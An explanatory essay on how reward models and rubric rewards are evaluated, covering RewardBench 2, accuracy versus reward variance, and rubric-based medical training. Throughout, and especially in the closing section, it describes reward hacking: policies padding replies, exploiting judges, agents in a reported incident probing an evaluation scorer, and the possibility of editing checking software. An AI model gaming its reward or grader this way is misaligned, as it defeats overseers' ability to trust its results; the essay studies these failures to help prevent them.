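A different metric came first on each collection. Most metrics did best on the data their developers had used, partly because the metrics had been trained on similar conversations and may have been tuned to them. Performance also depended on which systems wrote the replies. Word-overlap scores did surprisingly well on replies from simple systems, whose bad replies often contain irrelevant words, and poorly on replies from better systems. As with ADEM, this weakness matters more when a metric is used for training.

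Results at the two levels could also differ widely. FlowScore, a metric for whole conversations, had a correlation of 0.91 with human ratings of the chatbots in one contest, but 0.15 with ratings of single conversations from the same contest. On another collection, its conversation-level correlation was slightly below zero. The system-level results for two collections mean very little, because each had replies from only two systems and every metric therefore got a correlation of either 1 or −1.

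### Old metrics against large language models

Gehrmann ran a similar check across the two fields. The first experiment used a reward-model benchmark made up of pairs of translations with similar human ratings. The scorer has to pick the translation in each pair that people rated higher. The benchmark's creators had concluded that such pairs needed more sophisticated methods, but they had not tried any translation metrics. Gehrmann compared one such metric, CometKiwi, released in 2022 with 550 million parameters, with the two best models in the original tests.

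| Accuracy (%) | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse (32 billion parameters) | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| CometKiwi | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |

CometKiwi clearly won only for translations into Chinese. It was a point behind the best model for translations into German and lost badly for those into English. The experiment shows that a small specialised metric can compete with models many times its size, so reward-model researchers should include such metrics as baselines. It doesn't show that these metrics are better in general.

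In the second experiment, language models had to decide whether an article supported a summary of it. Gehrmann gave them the same instructions as the human annotators and tested them on 7,793 summaries. The models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached correlations of 0.42 to 0.50 with the annotators. A metric trained on judgements from the same dataset reached 0.59.

The trained metric may have had an advantage because it could learn these annotators' habits as well as how to recognise unsupported claims. The judges agreed with the annotators on 70 to 74% of summaries, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other (73%). GPT-5 and Gemini agreed 89% of the time. They may have relied on the same features of the text, so a second judge's agreement is weak evidence that the first is right. Gehrmann concludes only that it remains unclear whether prompted judges have caught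 up with trained metrics on this task.

### The sixth reply

A reward model can agree perfectly with people on a test and still be useless as a training signal. In this invented example, people rated five ordinary replies to a question from 1 to 5, and a reward model scored the same replies. The sixth reply, which was not in the test, apologises at length and answers nothing.

| Reply | People's rating | Reward |
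|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| B | 2.5 | −0.4 |
| C | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| D | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| E | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| F (only apologises) | 1.0 | 2.5 |

On the five tested replies, the reward model ranks all ten pairs correctly, and its rank correlation with people is 1. But it gives its highest score to F, the untested sixth reply, which is the worst of the six. Including F in the test would lower accuracy to 67% and the rank correlation to 0.14. In a large random sample where one reply in a thousand was like F, accuracy would still be 99.8%, so the test would barely reveal the problem.

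The harm depends on how hard a developer optimises, as with the stock phrase in the earlier example. If the starting model writes F once in a thousand replies and splits the rest equally among the other five, its average rating is 3.1. Best-of-4 raises the average to 4.1. But the best policy under a KL penalty of weight 0.1 almost always writes F, and the average falls to 1.0.

AutoJudge correlated reasonably well with raters, but it failed in much this way when Deriu and Cieliebak trained a policy against it. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) also describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies.

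### RewardBench 2

The first widely used benchmark for reward models, *RewardBench* (2024), measured accuracy on pairs of replies about chat, reasoning and safety. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) made a harder version, *RewardBench 2*, with 1,865 prompts, most of which came from real chatbot users and had not appeared in other tests. In five of the six subjects, the reward model has to score one good reply above three bad ones, so guessing gets 25% instead of 50%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the first version. The best averaged 84%, but only 66% on prompts with precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u".

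The sixth subject, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones. This tests the size of rewards as well as their order. Size matters because a reward model that strongly preferred "red" to "green" could teach a policy to always say red. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) dropped the 102 Ties prompts because they didn't fit its format, in which judges pick the best of four replies.

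Malik and colleagues then tested whether the benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is. They had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 replies to prompts from seven other benchmarks, on subjects including mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The average quality of the chosen replies correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' scores on RewardBench 2. The 113 models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get, so the figure is weaker evidence that the benchmark helps in choosing between two good models.

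Training gave a different result. The researchers trained the same starting policy separately with each of 17 of the reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before this training. Reward models with low scores on RewardBench 2 tended to produce weaker policies, but those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised the average to about 60.

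Some high-scoring reward models barely helped the policy. Malik and colleagues say this happened because these reward models had started from a different language model than the policy or had learned from different kinds of prompts. They advise developers to apply the method behind a top-scoring reward model to their own starting model and data, instead of downloading that reward model.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

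Malik and colleagues judged their policies with benchmarks, whereas Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human votes in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They had a Llama model with 8 billion parameters write 16 replies to each of 8,000 prompts. They used each of nine reward models to turn these replies into a set of preference pairs, then trained a separate copy of the Llama model on each set with DPO. They put the nine chatbots on Chatbot Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 votes in comparisons among them and three models without this training.

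They also tested the reward models on 16,038 earlier Arena votes, measuring each model's accuracy on single pairs and how well it ranked the 20 chatbots that had written the replies. The table shows five of the nine reward models.

| Reward model | Accuracy on single pairs | Rank correlation over 20 chatbots | Arena rating after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
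| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| None (starting model) | – | – | 1178 |

Of the nine reward models, Skywork-Gemma was the best at ranking chatbots and the worst at choosing between single replies, and training with it did not improve the starting model. Calculations from the published figures for all nine show that the final Arena rating has a correlation of 0.71 with accuracy on single replies and −0.05 with the rank correlation over chatbots. So response-level agreement was a useful guide to training, but system-level agreement was almost no guide.

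Accuracy was still an imperfect guide. Skywork-Llama was more accurate than OffsetBias but produced a lower-rated chatbot. The baseline NaiveVerbosityModel was more accurate overall (59.8%) than three of the nine reward models, but it was right in only 6.1% of the pairs where the shorter reply had won. It evidently relied almost entirely on length, which can't be seen from overall accuracy alone.

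Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's scores in its weaker categories predicted the outcome better than its average score did. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the outcome, but this is limited evidence against the benchmark because the researchers had picked models that already did well on it, which left little variation among them.

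All these correlations are uncertain because they come from only nine reward models and a single starting model. The differences were also modest. The first and last rows with a reward model are 43 points apart, which means the higher-rated model would win about 56% of votes. DPO trains on a fixed set of replies, so the reward models had less chance to fail on unfamiliar replies than they would have had in reinforcement learning.

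### Equal accuracy, unequal policies

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that studied misleading answers, did use reinforcement learning in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data, reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each model in turn served as the "golden" standard for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they measured the improvement of a policy trained on the other model's reward as a share of the improvement available from training on the golden reward.

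Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this share for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO. But reward models with nearly the same accuracy could lead to very different policies.

Accuracy would be enough in the simple case that Gao and colleagues described, where each reward is the true quality plus independent noise. If both follow normal distributions, a reply's expected quality, measured from the average, is a fixed share of its reward:

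share = sin²(π · (accuracy − 1/2)).

The share is 0.50 at 75% accuracy and 0.90 at 90%. Some of the combinations behaved roughly like this, with almost no fall in quality. With another golden model, quality eventually fell for nearly every reward model, so their errors must have been concentrated in replies that optimisation reached. The apology in the earlier example is an extreme case of such an error.

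The same team found that expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, barely predicted the outcome (0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO). Calibration was unlikely to matter in their experiments. Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, and the researchers ran PPO without a KL penalty, so multiplying all the rewards by ten would not have changed the best policy. Developers who use a KL penalty have more reason to care about calibration.

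### An accurate teacher can be a slow one

The size of rewards also affects how fast a policy learns. Suppose a policy writes two replies equally often, and a reward model scores the better one just 0.01 higher. The reward model is perfectly accurate, and best-of-n sampling would pick the better reply whenever both were among the candidates. But with a KL penalty of weight 0.1, the best policy writes the better reply only 52% of the time. Without the penalty, the best policy would always write it, but each training step would be tiny.

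Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) generalise this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They define reward variance as the variance of rewards across a policy's replies to a given prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise quality by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average reward variance over the training prompts at the start of training. Cutting V by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum tenfold, however accurate the reward model is.

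A developer can't always fix this by multiplying the rewards. A reward model may score good replies far above terrible ones and still give almost the same reward to everything a particular policy writes. Razin and colleagues put the rewards on a common scale before comparing them.

In their main experiment, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using another reward model's scores as the true reward in place of human judgments. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own replies and other models' replies. They made a sixth by compressing the true rewards without changing their order, so it was 100% accurate. Its variance was only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the other five, and it improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the imperfect reward models worked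 better than the true reward, whose variance was 0.26.

After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true quality. Accuracy on the policy's own replies had a correlation of −0.28, but only because the set included a perfectly accurate model designed to make the policy learn slowly. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. With just six reward models, these figures are more useful as an illustration of the theorem than as an estimate of how much variance matters in practice.

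High variance doesn't make up for inaccuracy. In a second experiment with public reward models, training with the highest-variance model increased that model's own score the most but did not produce the best policy. The best reward model also depended on the starting policy, as in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs. In longer training, policies trained on imperfect reward models stopped improving sooner and sometimes got worse.

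### Tests to add before training

High accuracy means that a reward model usually ranks the better reply first among replies like those in the test. That is good evidence that it can pick the best of a few replies from a similar model. For training, accuracy is mainly useful for ruling out bad reward models. Malik and colleagues call high accuracy necessary but not sufficient.

A developer can check reward variance without human ratings by sampling several replies to each training prompt from the policy and measuring how much their rewards vary. Measuring accuracy on the policy's own replies requires new judgements, and the evidence on whether these are worth collecting is mixed. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on other models' replies but low accuracy on the policy's own worked poorly for training the policy. Wen, Lou and colleagues found no consistent benefit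 from testing on the policy's replies, but their reward models all started from the same language model as the policy and differed only in how many of their training labels were wrong.

For PPO, accuracy predicted the result better when the test compared very good replies with middling ones, the comparisons that matter once a policy has improved. For the same total number of replies, using fewer prompts with more replies each usually helped. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) also recommend many comparisons per prompt in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*. They advise taking replies from a variety of models and making the good and bad replies as similar as possible in everything except correctness, so that a reward model can't score well by relying on length or style.

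Any of these tests could leave out the apology. A developer can add known tricks to a test, as Vasselli and colleagues did, but optimising replies a little for the score and then checking them can reveal new ones. Frick and colleagues used reward models to choose among up to 32 replies to questions with checkable answers. On a programming test, many of the models chose worse answers as the number of candidates grew, which a test on pairs would not have shown.

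Kim and colleagues designed their tests to predict this kind of over-optimisation, but they warn against making prediction of it the only goal. Tests that tracked over-optimisation extremely closely were worse at predicting some measures of the trained policy's performance. One possible reason is that a reward model with very low variance may cause little over-optimisation simply because the policy learns little from it.

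## How do present reward models differ from the old dialogue scores?

ADEM learned from about 4,000 rated replies, and reversing the words in replies did not change their average score. Today's rewards come from far stronger scorers and sometimes don't involve human taste, so one could argue that we can learn little about them from such a crude metric. Better scorers have helped before. According to Gehrmann, text generators trained to maximise word overlap wrote disfluent text, and newer metrics that compared meaning significantly reduced this kind of reward hacking.

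### Answers a computer can check

In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with software that compares the final answer with a known one or runs a program on test cases. The software's output, called a verifiable reward, is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Because this reward doesn't model human preferences, a wrong answer gets no credit for being long, flattering or familiar.

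But the software rewards only what it checks. When Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, people found it harder to catch the policy's faulty programs. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) points out that a reward for the final answer also ignores the reasoning behind it.

Verifiable rewards also work for conversations in which the user has a definite goal. NJFun received one when it searched its database for exactly what the caller wanted, and τ-bench can check whether an airline agent did what the user asked. But software can't look up whether a reply consoled someone or gave good advice about a quarrel, so developers still need some model of human judgement for such requests, as they did in the 2010s.

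### How a rubric turns into a number

A rubric is a checklist for a prompt. A model judge decides whether the reply meets each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts:

r(x, y) = Σ wⱼ · cⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ.

Here cⱼ is 1 if reply y to prompt x meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. A verifiable reward is the special case with a single criterion that software can check. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls (mistakes to avoid) 0.9.

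Suppose a parent writes that their baby has a fever, and two replies compete under this invented rubric.

| Criterion | Weight | Short reply | Long reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains when to seek urgent care | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Asks for the baby's age and temperature | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Recommends fluids | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Suggests light clothing | 0.3 | No | Yes |
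| Avoids recommending aspirin | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 2.6/3.9 = 0.67 | 2.9/3.9 = 0.74 |

The long reply wins although it leaves out what the parent most needs to know, but a developer can see why from the rubric verdicts. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such verdicts show which of two replies is better, whereas a preference between the replies doesn't show which criteria each one met.

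### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, guided by reference answers. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In one version, a formula added up the judge's verdicts on the individual criteria. In another, which did better overall, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the reply a single rating from 1 to 10.

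HealthBench is a set of 5,000 medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. On this test, the policy trained with a single rubric-based rating scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a policy trained on ratings without a rubric. Its advantage was up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

A smaller experiment suggests that much of the benefit came from the reference answers. Training on plain ratings gave a HealthBench score of 23.9%, and giving the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7%. Rubrics based on reference answers raised it further, to 35.9%, but rubrics written without them gave only 32.0%. BLEU had also worked much better as a reward when its references were good.

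GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards in training and also graded the main results. A policy that had learned to exploit this judge would therefore have kept its advantage on HealthBench. The multiple-choice gain is more reliable evidence, but it is much smaller.

### Higher scores, worse answers

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, checked for this problem by using a panel of three stronger models to review criteria that the policy had just learned to satisfy, according to its training judge. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge in medical training, the share that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With gpt-oss-120b, a much better judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They accepted half of a two-part requirement, gave credit for something the reply only implied, or treated a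 mention of the right topic as enough.

A better judge can't make up for a poor rubric, though. After medical training with gpt-oss-120b, the panel preferred the trained policy for 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model for 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

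About 90% of the weight in these rubrics was for including something, and only 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. In F1 terms, the rubrics measured recall and almost ignored precision. A longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion, so length bias can return even if no rater or judge prefers long replies. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this explanation rests on correlations. They also trained only once per setting and had no human readers compare the replies.

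*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested the explanation more directly by changing how the reward combined the same criteria. In the table, coverage is the score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria, the type used in training. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, such as whether the reply states an emergency referral clearly. A model judge graded a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on both.

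| Medical training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, single overall rating | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage and cut appropriateness by more than half. Before training, the researchers had edited the original model's answers to see how the reward changed. Naming a medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever," the trained policy replied with about 10,900 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case.

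When criteria are grouped, a reply earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Suppose the fever rubric put the criteria on urgent care, the baby's age and temperature, and aspirin in one group and the other three in another. The short reply would keep its 0.67, and the long one would fall from 0.74 to 0.33. Grouping recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and using a single overall rating recovered nearly 40%. Neither restored the policy's original appropriateness, but imitating example answers raised appropriateness to 66.3.

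Rubric training worked better in conversation than in medicine. Two model judges comparing replies without a rubric preferred the untrained model in only 24% and 45% of dialogue comparisons, and in less than 2% of writing comparisons. Appropriateness still fell by 7 points in dialogue but rose by 16 in writing. Rubric training can therefore improve open-ended replies, but the medical results show that it can fail badly when one omission matters more than everything else.

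A fixed rubric can also become outdated as the policy changes. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) therefore adds criteria during training by comparing pairs of replies, much like collecting fresh preference data for a reward model. This improved results by up to 8 percentage points over training with only human-written rubrics. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead leaves out some criteria at random at each step, so exploiting any one loophole earns reward less reliably.

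### Weights from a regression or from a developer

PARADISE got its weights by fitting a formula to users' satisfaction, while a rubric's weights usually reflect what its author thinks is important. The fitted formula rewarded ELVIS for failing to understand callers, which no designer would have chosen to do. But a designer might have wrongly guessed that callers cared more about completing the task than about being understood.

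The exact weights may matter less than this contrast suggests. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer AI agents, compared one fixed set of weights with weights that a judge chose for each task. The fixed weights scored 0.1 to 3.0 points higher on safety, and usefulness differed by at most one point. In the medical experiment above, changing the weights didn't help either.

As long as the reward is a sum, a policy can make up for any omission with enough minor points. In the fever example, raising the weight for urgent care from 1.0 to 1.4 puts the short reply ahead, 3.0 to 2.9. Adding one more optional criterion that only the long reply meets puts the short reply behind again, 3.0 to 3.2.

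*MatrixReward* (2026) observes that the best criterion weights for judging a reply may not be the best for training. If all the policy's current replies mention urgent care, that criterion is still essential but gives the policy nothing to learn from. *MetaRubric* (2026) adjusts the weights during training in response to the policy's mistakes.

Developers can also learn the weights from people again. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses human comparisons of paired replies to train a model to write rubrics for emotional conversations. The model learns to give the most weight to the kind of support that features most in the preferred reply. This fits the rubric to what people want, but it also reintroduces their biases.

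### Judges that reason before scoring

A reasoning reward model writes out an argument before it gives a score. ADEM compressed each reply into 50 numbers, while a reasoning judge can redo a calculation or compare the reply with the user's instructions point by point. A developer can also read the argument, although it may not be the real basis for the score.

Liu and colleagues found that training with a reasoning judge can produce policies that a stronger judge rates more highly, but that some of those policies deceive both judges. The higher ratings also depended on the reasoning judge reasoning at sufficient length, which adds a lot of computation because the judge has to score every reply in training.

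Other results suggest that reasoning doesn't guarantee accuracy. Mahmoud and colleagues required an explanation for every verdict, but GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for criteria the reply hadn't met. In Gehrmann's test on summaries, even the models with large reasoning budgets did worse than a trained metric. Reasoning judges are much less likely than ADEM to reward scrambled words, but a policy can still get a high score from them with a bad argument.

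### Old metrics in a new formula

*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines older metrics with model judges, much as PARADISE combined success and costs. It needs fewer than 100 pieces of user feedback. A language model writes criteria for the model judges, and the software adds candidates from a bank of 48 published metrics, including BLEU, perplexity, distinct-n and several reward models. A regression then selects about five scores and weights them to predict the feedback. The software also discards any model-written criterion with a negative weight, since a high score on a criterion meant to measure quality shouldn't count against a reply.

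The benefit varied by task. For product descriptions, the combined score had a Kendall correlation of 0.38 with people's ratings, compared with 0.27 for a single model judge. For chatbot helpfulness, the combined score reached 0.34, while the single judge and the best published metric each reached 0.33. In development tests on helpfulness, using only published metrics worked better than using only newly written judges (0.38 against 0.31). This doesn't show that BLEU is a good metric, because the modern reward models among those metrics may account for most of the result.

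Ryan and colleagues also used AutoMetrics as a reward for an airline agent on τ-bench. The agent completed 60% of 25 test tasks before optimisation, 68% after optimisation for verified success, and 72% after optimisation for the AutoMetrics score. The difference between the last two is well within the margin of error.

This was a mild test of AutoMetrics as a reward. The optimiser rewrote the agent's prompt but did not train the model. The researchers fitted the score to verified results from the training tasks, whereas a real user would have only people's opinions. They also left out the published metrics and used only newly written judges, so the experiment shows that a fitted combination of judges can guide optimisation, but not that older metrics help in such a reward.

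### Training on near misses

Many trained metrics learned to tell a real reply from one taken at random from another conversation. A random reply is usually off topic, so a metric can do well by checking little more than the topic. In *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation*, Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham (2021) trained metrics on replies that were on topic but wrong. If someone asks how long it took you to get your licence, "We will bring our license and documents" mentions the licence but doesn't answer the question.

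Two methods generated wrong replies that stayed on topic. The first blanked out parts of a relevant sentence and filled the gaps to suit a different conversation. The second wrote a reply to a different conversation but included keywords from the current one. Training on these replies raised accuracy from 78% to about 87% on a test with wrong replies that people had deliberately kept on topic. Training on examples written by people gave 91%.

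The keyword method also raised the correlation with human ratings of 1,500 replies from 0.30 to 0.38, compared with 0.35 for the human-written examples. Deriu and Cieliebak's artificial bad replies had lowered AutoJudge's correlation, so the choice of examples probably matters. Even the improved metrics gave low scores to good indirect replies, such as answering an invitation to a concert with "It is supposed to rain this week." Gupta and colleagues did not train a policy against their metrics, so we don't know whether the improvement would persist under optimisation.

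Researchers now apply the same idea to reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained theirs to reject padded replies, and *RubricArmor* (2026) uses an adversarial process to find and repair a rubric's defects before reinforcement learning begins. These methods remove loopholes that a person or program has already found, but they can't cover every trick a policy might discover later.

### Policies that study their scorer

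Modern policies are also more capable, which makes the old problem worse. Before Jason Hutchens wrote HeX, he read the transcripts of earlier Loebner contests to find out what judges noticed. BlenderBot, which could not do such research, found its fixed reply by trial and error when researchers trained it against MAUDE. A capable language model can read its instructions, work out how someone is likely to grade its answer, and plan accordingly.

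According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR, which evaluates AI models, concluded in August 2026 that the agents involved in a break-in at Hugging Face were mainly trying to learn how their evaluation's scorer worked. The incident happened during a security evaluation, not RLHF, so it doesn't show how often chatbots reason this way about a reward model.

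If a policy reasons about its grader, some of the usual protections may weaken. A KL penalty discourages replies that the starting model would rarely write, but if that model already tends to reason about its grader, the policy can exploit a flaw without moving far from its starting point. Gao and colleagues' over-optimisation curves may not hold for such a policy either. Even verifiable rewards can be exploited, because a policy with access to the checking software could change the result instead of solving the problem.
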